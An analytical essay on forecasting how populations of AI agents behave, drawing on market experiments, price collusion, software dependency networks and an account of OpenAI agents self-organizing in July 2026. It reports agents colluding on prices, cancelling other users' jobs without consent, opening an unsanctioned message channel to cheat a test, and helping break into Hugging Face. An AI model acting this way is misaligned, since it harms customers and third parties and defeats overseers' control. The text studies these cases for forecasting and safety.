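Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much Smith's result depends on the traders' reasoning. They ran double auctions with business students and then with programs that chose prices at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each auction had 12 traders. The programs chose whole-number prices from 1 to 200, had no memory and did not respond to the market. Some could bid or ask any price in that range. Others followed a budget rule that kept buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers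 from asking less than their cost.

With the budget rule, the random traders realized close to 99 percent of the possible gains, about as much as the students. Without it, they realized no more than about 90 percent.

The rule works partly by affecting who trades. Suppose the going price is 60 and each buyer bids at random between zero and what the item is worth to it. A buyer that values the item at 140 will bid above 60 in 57 percent of its attempts, while one that values it at 65 will do so in only 8 percent. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to get the goods, even though they all bid at random.

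The strongest argument for comparing agents to a market is that a market's efficiency may come from its rules. If it does, a market should stay efficient when its traders change, even from people to language models. A forecast based on firms or ant colonies, by contrast, depends on agents resembling employees or ants in some respect.

Later critics showed that the result is narrower than this. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that prices in the random markets never settled. The standard deviation of prices in a trading period was typically 8.5 with random traders and 1.7 with people. Prices did seem to converge within a period, but mainly because the traders with the most to gain tend to leave first. In an example from *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999), the buyer willing to pay the most and the seller willing to accept the least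 could agree on any price from 30 to 140, while the last pair able to trade could agree only on a price from 55 to 65. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by giving each used buying or selling opportunity to another trader, so that supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged among people, but not among random traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the budget rule is a rule of the market. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but cannot stop them from bidding more than an item is worth to them, because only they know that value. Traders who refuse to trade at a loss are therefore showing a small amount of rationality of their own. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the result also depends on a detail of the trading procedure that earlier readers had missed. Ladley adds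 that efficiency falls when traders trade in several linked markets, as agents buying and selling for a company often would.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, holds that some market outcomes are sensitive to the traders' intelligence and others are not. The 1993 experiment supports a forecast that agents that refuse losing deals will realize most of the gains from trade in a simple auction, but not a forecast that their prices will be stable or informative.

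### Language models under the same rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules. All eight traders ran the same language model, and Chupilkin repeated the experiment with four models. The table shows the percentage of possible gains from trade they realized.

| Trading rules | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
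| Call market: everyone submits a sealed offer and a formula matches them | 88.6 | 63.8 (Claude Sonnet) | 100.0 (Gemini) |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 35.2 (Gemini) | 89.1 (GPT-5) |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5 | 54.8 (Claude Sonnet) | 74.8 (GPT-5) |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2 | 51.1 (Claude Sonnet) | 85.8 (GPT-5) |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4 | 33.2 (Claude Sonnet) | 81.0 (Gemini) |

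The rules also affected who gained. Buyers received 84 percent of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14 percent when buyers did, because the side that posted prices tended to offer generous terms. Gode and Sunder were right that rules matter a great deal, but the traders matter too, since Gemini was perfect under one set of rules and the worst of the four under another.

More capable traders can do worse. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Agents realized 36 to 91 percent of the possible gains, depending on the model and the round. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bids and asks to close, so many rounds reached the limit of 300 turns before the agents had made the available deals. The smaller GPT-5.4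 mini did best, though even in its last round prices varied about three times as much as among Smith's human traders.

Random traders do well partly because they never hold out for a slightly better price. GPT-5.4 might have done better in a longer round, but trading slowly is itself a disadvantage. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested agents in a different type of market, where people often drive prices far above an asset's underlying value before a crash. Most of the models traded near that value, as textbook theory predicts. Human markets are therefore an unreliable guide to whether agents will trade well or badly under a given set of rules.

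### Two proposals for an economy of agents

The idea of software agents that shop and bargain for people dates back to at least the 1990s. Hadfield and Koh ask which results of economics would still hold if AI agents did much of the buying and selling. One of their concerns is that an agent always acts on an imperfect estimate of what its user wants. If agents' mistakes are independent and unbiased, they roughly cancel out in a large market, and prices still reflect what people want. If many agents favour the same marketplace or fall for the same trick, the mistakes add up, and prices reflect the agents' bias as well as people's wishes. Prices then no longer aggregate information from across the market in the way Hayek described.

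Hadfield and Koh also discuss bargaining. A person can get better terms by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal, and it is easier to choose an AI agent's preferences than an employee's. But if both sides send stubborn agents, they may lose deals that would have benefited both. On the other hand, agents may be able to make commitments that people can't. In theory, two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's code.

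*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, and describes these economies by their origin and boundary. People may design a sandbox economy, or it may arise spontaneously as companies adopt agents. Its boundary may be impermeable, which keeps its problems out of the human economy, or permeable. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for payment in a special currency for agents, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

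Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and highly permeable economy unless someone intervenes. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. The risk also depends on how much agents can do without approval. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects financial agents to work mostly under human supervision in the near term.

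Distinguishing designed markets from spontaneous ones helps forecasters because a designed market has known rules. In Chupilkin's experiment, the gap between the best and worst rules was 32 percentage points. A forecaster who knows that a platform will run a call market can predict a good deal about its efficiency before knowing much about the agents, which isn't possible for a spontaneous market.

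### Agents that fix prices

Competition keeps prices down because a seller can win customers by undercutting the others. Sellers may keep prices high, however, if they expect retaliation for a cut. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used a simulated market with four sellers, where each earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, it earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less in each later round than it did at the monopoly price. Two rounds of retaliation therefore cost it 0.24, more than it gained from the cut.

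Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pairs of simple learning algorithms can learn on their own to set prices above the competitive level, without communicating. As Lee recounts, each algorithm tried different prices and kept a running estimate of how profitable each one was. The algorithms learned to punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price. Economists still dispute whether this is real coordination or a result of trying too few alternatives. Evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with collusion, since profit margins rose where both of two local rivals adopted pricing software, but not where only one did.

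Anthropic's pricing game used language models, which can also negotiate. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximize their own profits. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also arrive at the same price by competing, so matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than agreed minimums.

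Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion without an explicit agreement is easier to disrupt. They told some agents to maximize long-run profit ("patient" agents) and others to care only about the short run.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
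| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, perhaps because they could make explicit deals or because they ran on newer models. A forecast of collusion should therefore specify how many sellers there are, whether they can talk privately, and how much their goals and data differ.

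### Why similar traders weaken competition

To collude without talking, sellers must settle on the same high price and predict how the others will react to a price cut. Sellers that run on the same model can do both more easily. In Lee's experiment, all 220 sellers running Gemini opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 running Claude opened at exactly 2.50. Four Claude sellers together captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, and four Gemini sellers captured 72 percent.

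Similarity is only part of the explanation. Four DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent, and four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reliably help customers. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent, more than either model did alone, while markets with one seller of each model captured 2 percent. Lee used each company's cheapest model with almost no reasoning, so the rankings may not hold for other models. The GPT result also supports Struski and colleagues' warning that a high price does not prove collusion if agents fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding.

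Similar buyers cause a different problem, because they all want the same thing at once. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports tests in which 16 agents each had one computing job and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. All the agents had seen evidence that the larger server, which had been down, was working again. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and had an explanation of how servers recover, all nine chose the larger server every time. Six jobs finished, three failed and the smaller server stood idle. If two of the agents had chosen the smaller server, eight jobs would have finished. Any one agent that switched would have been certain to succeed, instead of having a two-in-three chance.

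When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without explaining its purpose, agents running two other models spread out and finished more jobs. People in a market differ without being assigned numbers, because they have different budgets, habits and information.

Prices might not solve the crowding. In another test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it turned away all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. Agents in a market would also see the same prices, so identical agents might all rush towards a low price or away from a high one at the same time.

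Crowding can also arise when agents choose trading partners. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares agents with people in markets for expert services, where the seller knows more than the buyer. Agents generally participated more than people did, but they concentrated their trade much more on particular sellers.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

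A market model assumes that each party has its own representative. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether this serves users well when they share a scarce resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They cite only a few earlier studies that gave each party its own agent, including one based on Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market.

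In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for coordinators and 7 percent for teams that could not communicate. With Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 12, 32 and 2 percent. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

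Coordinators also did better in most comparisons in the other three settings, which involved a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders and bookings. In group orders, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the failed attempts with Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran the attempts unchanged.

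These results are evidence against separate agents, but only weak evidence against markets. Hayek's argument for prices applies when knowledge is too scattered for anyone to collect, and here the coordinator received every request directly. The computing budget also had no price, so an agent with a trivial job had no reason to leave room for an urgent one. In the code-merging setting, teams of Opus 5 agents did better than the coordinator once every agent had a list of the changes that mattered most to the release manager. The list served part of the purpose of a price, because each agent could use it to compare its own job with the others. Nobody has shown that real prices would work as well, but the experiment suggests that the teams needed information about priorities more than they needed a coordinator.

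### What markets take for granted

Trade requires separate owners or separate budgets. Two agents that belong to one company gain nothing by charging each other unless the company gives each its own budget, which it might do to auction scarce computing time among them.

Markets also require property, so that one party can't take what another has. Agents have no reason to pay for something they can take. In the shared computing budget, the software let agents cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

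Most trade beyond a simple swap depends on promises, which courts and reputation help people keep. Anthropic observes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Their owners have both, so a company whose agent breaks a contract can be sued. Lawsuits work less well when agents make millions of deals too small to sue over. Reputation also requires a lasting identity, and an owner can restart a dishonest agent under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials that other agents can verify. Agents may sometimes keep promises without any of this. When Mythos 5 instances held a contest to settle their conflict, the losers kept their promises, but this was a single experiment with copies of one model.

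### Where the comparison holds

Markets are a better reference class than firms or ant colonies for agents with different goals, because traders don't need to care about each other's results. Where agents have separate owners and must pay for what they use, a forecaster can reasonably expect bargaining and prices. The comparison is much weaker for agents inside one company, since the company can assign the work.

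The market comparison is weakest on how similar the members are to one another. Hayek's buyers and sellers differ in what they know and want. Agents acting for different users also have different information and goals, but if they run on the same few models, they may still open with the same price or crowd onto the same server. A forecaster should check which models the traders use before relying on the usual benefits of competition.

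Prices are an efficient way to communicate, since one number can replace a long explanation. But agents can also exchange private messages with almost no effort, which makes it easier to fix prices. Most enforcement comes from outside, through the platform's rules and the owners' legal duties, so designed markets will probably be more orderly than spontaneous ones.

High prices normally attract new sellers, and companies can add agents within minutes. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a fifth seller was enough to bring prices close to the competitive level. New agents would lower prices less if they ran on the same model as the existing sellers and joined their private agreement.

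Owners can replace agents that earn too little, and Lee's results suggest that this might weaken collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, so if every owner switched to the most profitable model, only DeepSeek sellers would remain. DeepSeek sellers colluded much less than Gemini or Claude sellers did.

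## Software ecosystems

Programmers usually build much of a program from packages, which are pieces of reusable code that other people publish and maintain. A software ecosystem is a large set of separately maintained packages that depend on one another. Programmers get packages from public registries, which are online catalogues that let a computer find and install them automatically.

AI agents are software, so comparing them to other software is partly literal, whereas comparing them to ants or traders borrows a mechanism from something of a different kind. Agents run on a few shared models and install shared tools, so for some questions a forecaster can put them in the same class as earlier software and count past cases. Those cases suggest that a population of agents will come to rely on a few components, and that many agents will fail at once when one of those components fails.

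### How packages depend on one another

The largest registry, npm, holds packages written in JavaScript. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) analysed 676,539 npm packages and the 199,327 maintainers who could publish new versions of them. It found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, any of whom could run code on the user's computer.

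Few programmers choose to trust that many strangers. In 2018 the average package directly depended on only 2.8 others, but each of those had dependencies of its own. If each package added 2.8 new ones, with no overlap, four steps would lead to 94 packages. At the 2011 average of 1.3, four steps would lead to only 8. A small rise in direct dependencies therefore greatly increases the total.

Some packages also matter far more than others. Between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry, depended directly or indirectly on each of the five most influential. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry. This structure grew out of many separate decisions to reuse code, without anyone planning it.

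Concentration also makes protection cheaper. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts.

### Left-pad

The small left-pad package only added characters to the left of a piece of text until it reached a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also had a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted that name. According to npm, the company that ran the registry, the two sides couldn't agree, so npm awarded the name to Kik. Existing versions of Koçulu's kik package would have stayed available, and nothing would have broken.

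On 22 March 2016, Koçulu withdrew kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning the people who used them. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began to log hundreds of failures a minute, because projects that used left-pad could no longer install it, and neither could projects that used those projects.

Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, had published a replacement that did the same thing, but the failures continued. The registry's rules didn't let Westland reuse an old version number, so the replacement was version 1.0.0. Several widely used tools got left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which accepted only version 0.0.3. The company then restored version 0.0.3 from a backup, which it had never done before. It finished at 4:55 p.m., and by its count the disruption had lasted two and a half hours.

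Left-pad was trivial to write and easy to replace, so the damage from its removal came from its position in the network and the rigid way other packages referred to it. npm then announced that it would make packages that others needed harder to withdraw. Zimmermann and colleagues found that growth in dependencies paused around 2016, perhaps because of left-pad, but later resumed.

A component can also do harm when it changes. In 2018 an attacker used social engineering to gain publishing rights to a package called event-stream, removed the original maintainer and added malicious code. 5,466 other packages depended on event-stream directly or indirectly, and Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 packages with at least that many dependents.

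### A bacterium and an operating system

Heavy reliance on shared parts seems characteristic of things people design. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan et al., 2010) compared the network of genes that control one another in the bacterium *E. coli* with Linux's network of functions, which are small units of code that other code can call to do a task.

*Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer 2010) describes how researchers sorted the genes of *E. coli* and the functions of Linux into three levels. Master regulators control others and are not controlled themselves, middle managers control some and are controlled by others, and workhorses control nothing. Master regulators and middle managers make up less than 5 percent of the bacterium's genes but more than 80 percent of Linux's functions, so in Linux many controllers share a few workhorses. The groups of parts that different master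 regulators activate overlap in about 80 percent of cases in Linux and 5 percent in *E. coli*.

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network developed. Mutations are random, and one that damages a gene needed by many processes can disable them all, so natural selection favours separate groups of genes and leaves the most connected genes largely unchanged. Programmers reuse a function because it saves work, and if it causes trouble they can rewrite it. The most heavily used parts of Linux have changed quickly. The bacterium's network is therefore more robust, while Linux's took less work to build.

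The people who set up AI agents also have good reason to reuse what already works. Their agents will probably share parts, as Linux functions do. A fault in a shared part could then affect every agent that uses it, but someone could also repair it for all of them. Microbes that depend on their neighbours for functions they have lost have nobody to make such a repair.

Whole software packages resemble gene networks more than individual functions do. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* found that packages in Debian, an operating system built on Linux, formed fairly distinct groups and resembled gene networks in several other ways. An agent's underlying model is more like a Linux function that many other functions call, because the agent uses it for every decision. The tools an agent installs are more like packages, and a fault in one affects only the agents that use it.

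### Registries for agent skills

Agents now have their own registries, which mostly distribute skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task. It may contain little or no code, but an agent that follows it can run commands, send data and change files.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 different skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), the registry LobeHub offered 288,000 skills, Skills.sh 91,000, ClawHub 64,000 and SkillsDirectory 36,000, though the same skill may appear in more than one registry.

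In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tracked ClawHub, which lists skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, but the boom was short. Sixty-three percent of the skills listed in June dated from March and April, and by May the monthly number of new skills had fallen to a fraction of its peak.

The most popular tenth of the skills received 47 percent of all downloads, while half had 515 downloads or fewer. But a popular skill isn't necessarily one that other skills need. Nobody seems to have published figures for skills like those Zimmermann and colleagues published for npm, so it is uncertain whether removing a single skill could do as much damage as removing left-pad did.

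Few people publicly review these skills. On ClawHub, 78 percent had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills Xiong and Zhang could read, 85 percent contained text suggesting that the agent would need sensitive abilities, most often running commands or using the network. Such text is normal in useful skills, so it doesn't show that a skill is harmful.

Automatic scanners are a poor substitute for human review. ClawHub used three, and they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged. Two security specialists examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61 percent of the skills that the specialists thought needed human review, and the worst caught 22 percent. The 180 skills were drawn from only 276 that met strict conditions, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

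*Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans marked 46.8 percent of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23 percent on Skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. Because scanners disagree so much about the same skills, these figures may reflect differences between the scanners more than differences between the marketplaces. Forecasters should be wary of any single estimate of how many skills are dangerous.

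### Monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region that grows a single variety of a crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. The report was published by a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft, but its technical argument doesn't depend on the association's motives.

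Geer and colleagues distinguish random faults from cascades. A spare computer can take over when another's disk wears out, but if a malicious program exploits a flaw in Windows, a spare that runs Windows is no help, because it has the same flaw. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the next machine was likely to have the same weakness. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different kinds of computer protect against cascades.

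Geer (2005), in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, calculated how small a risk is enough to endanger a large organization. Suppose each of y users has a chance x of bringing in an infection that then spreads to everyone. The chance that the organization is infected is

1 − (1 − x)^y.

With 5,000 users, the chance that at least one is compromised reaches 50 percent when each user's risk is about 1 in 7,200. The same calculation would apply to 5,000 agents if any one of them could pick up a malicious instruction and pass it on to all the rest. This is a worst case, because real agents will sometimes refuse such an instruction.

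Geer also acknowledged a case for monoculture, which is that an owner can manage risk consistently if all the machines are alike. This case is especially strong for AI agents, because a company can correct a model once and give every agent the corrected version. The strategy works only if the company finds flaws before they cause serious harm.

### Independent and shared errors

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose several agents check the same payment, and each has a 5 percent chance of missing a fraud. If their errors are independent, the chance that all n agents miss it is 0.05^n. Now suppose that 1 percent of frauds exploit a blind spot in the model that all the agents run on. Each agent still misses 5 percent overall, so it must miss a fraction r of the other frauds, where 0.01 + 0.99r = 0.05 and r is about 0.04. The chance that all of them miss a fraud is then

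0.01 + 0.99r^n.

| Agents checking | Errors independent | 1 percent of frauds fool every agent | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 5% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1.00% | 5% |

Each extra agent makes the check 20 times safer if the agents' errors are independent, but if the agents share even a small blind spot, the third agent adds little safety and the next seven add almost none.

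Shared errors are easy to overlook because they don't raise the average number of failures. If 1,000 agents each have a 5 percent chance of failing on a given day, an average of 50 fail per day, whether failures are independent or shared. When failures are independent, the daily number usually stays between about 36 and 64. When they are completely shared, all 1,000 agents fail on one day in 20, on average, and none fail on the other days. A company that watched such agents for a week could easily conclude that they never fail.

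### Do different models fail independently?

Using different models should help, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this by repeating a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 27 programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

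Ron and colleagues had coding agents built on 23 models implement the same specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each of these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit in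 a circle of radius 8.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, though none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed. Programs can look quite different and still contain the same error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes separate measures of how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

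When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs still fell from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the original average. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share.

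The experiment covers a single specification, and programs written by people in 1986 also tended to fail together on it. It is good evidence that mixing models doesn't guarantee independent failures, but weak evidence that agents are more prone to shared failures than people are. A forecaster who learns that a population runs on five models shouldn't assume it has five independent chances to catch an error.

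### Agents that make the same choices

Agents that share a model can also make the same choice when there is no right answer. In Anthropic's early game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", though almost any name would have done. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another.

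According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their context (the instructions and information they have) and the software around the model, so agents that are alike in all three behave alike. Similar behaviour had caused trouble earlier for Carlini's sixteen agents, which all fixed the same compiler bug.

The consequences are worse when agents compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

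The branch names are clearer evidence than the queue that agents think alike, because no agent gained anything by choosing the same name as the others. In the queue, an agent that made fewer requests risked losing its place, so a varied group might have flooded the system too. Similarity probably made the flood worse, since agents that reason alike will find the same trick at about the same time. A limit on requests per agent would have helped however similar the agents were.

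All of these agents ran on Anthropic's models and began with much the same information. Anthropic expects agents elsewhere to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The similarity should be strongest just after many copies start work on the same task and weaken as each copy gathers its own information.

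Similarity also matters more when agents are closely connected. Gong argues that the risk AI poses to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied the agents are, how tightly their actions are linked and how many rely on the same suppliers. The argument is theoretical and Gong has not fully tested it, but it fits the calculation above, in which a more accurate model would fail less often but still fail everywhere at once.

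### Packages have no goals

A software package has no goals and only executes its code, so it cannot negotiate, change roles or decide that another package is in its way. Anthropic's three AI instances with conflicting orders did all of these things within four hours. Dependency networks therefore give forecasters no basis for predicting alliances, hierarchies or sabotage among agents.

The people who maintain packages have goals. The left-pad failure began with a dispute over a name, and Koçulu, Westland and the company all made decisions that changed the outcome. In a software ecosystem, the packages that others rely on are separate from the parties that make decisions, but an AI agent can be both, because other agents may depend on its work and it may then decide to stop doing it.

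This flexibility could make agents better at coping with a missing component. If an installation failed because left-pad 0.0.3 was missing, an agent could read the error message and switch to version 1.0.0, or write the few lines of code itself. It could also make a poor substitution that nobody notices, whereas the failures in 2016 were obvious within minutes. Forecasts based on past software failures may therefore overestimate how often a missing component will stop agents and underestimate how often it will cause hidden errors.

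### Where agents resemble packages

Software ecosystems are most useful for forecasting the effects of shared components, but packages differ from one another more than agents do. Most packages do different jobs and share only some dependencies, while agents may share the model that makes all their decisions, so a flaw in it can affect everything they do. Past software incidents are therefore more likely to understate the danger of correlated failure than to exaggerate it.

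Enforcement works similarly. A registry's operator can reassign a name, restore a version or refuse a listing, but it doesn't assign work to anyone. A model's supplier has more power, because it can change or withdraw the model for every agent that relies on it. Forecasters who want to know who could stop a population of agents should look at its suppliers as well as its owners.

Publishing a package on npm takes a single command, and withdrawing one was nearly as easy until the left-pad incident. Companies can start and stop agents just as quickly. npm's history suggests that once others depend on a member, its departure causes more trouble than its arrival did, and that operators tend to restrict departures only after something has gone wrong.

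Users select packages and skills one at a time and mostly just ignore the ones they don't want. ClawHub still listed 97.5 percent of its June skills three weeks later, including many that hardly anyone used. Companies have to pay to keep agents running, so useless agents should disappear much faster than useless skills.

Software ecosystems are a poor match for populations of agents on the other two features. Packages exchange data in fixed formats, which takes little computation. Agents communicate in ordinary language, which takes more but lets them handle situations that nobody foresaw. Packages also have no goals, so software ecosystems can't help us predict how far agents will share goals.

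## How OpenAI's agents organized themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages and developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. Forecasters can use the case to test predictions based on firms, insect colonies, microbial consortia, markets and software ecosystems.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills, giving each its own task and its own computing budget. Many of the tasks were impossible, though the test's designers hadn't intended this. The agents that found one another worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

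*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organized themselves. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

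### From a request for help to a division of labour

One agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that it could leave short texts in a software store that all the agents used, and on the evening of July 8 it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder of this message board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

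By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of those that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half contained information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and 5 percent dealt with coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait. The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers classified messages by their opening words and so missed orders inside replies.

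Some agents looked for others with exactly the same task and formed teams with them. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the founder's task but a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The investigators call this newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It reasoned that the agents could form a broad coalition but were making "too many duplicate efforts", and it began to assign work.

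This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all assignments over the periods when it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20 percent on July 9 to 5 percent by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that came directly or indirectly from the coordinator, which is compatible with a true share of about 17 to 48 percent.

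Other coordinators appeared as the group grew, and on July 11 several directed agents to particular parts of the group's largest project, the attack on Hugging Face. But most agents seem to have chosen the project themselves. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven hoped to learn how OpenAI would mark the test, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents; some had more than one reason. After one agent reported an early success, participation rose from about 20 percent of active agents to over 90 percent by that afternoon.

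### Rules that nobody could enforce

The agents developed a few shared commands. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed action, and STOP to call for a halt. An agent could also be the "owner" of a shared item, which meant others should not change it without permission.

In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the team had agreed that only the owner would make changes. The teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked its group whether it could email a real person. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped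 it.

The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a HOLD, and a third found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to wait. No agent could punish another for any of this, so the rules depended on agents choosing to follow them.

New practices spread by imitation. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created one because the main list had become too long, and others copied it. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. The agents then adopted digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had published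 the keys needed for this, and they signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

Short messages were easy to send, but the board limited message length, so agents had to split files into pieces to share them. The 5,161 files took up almost 973,000 entries, or nearly 190 each.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

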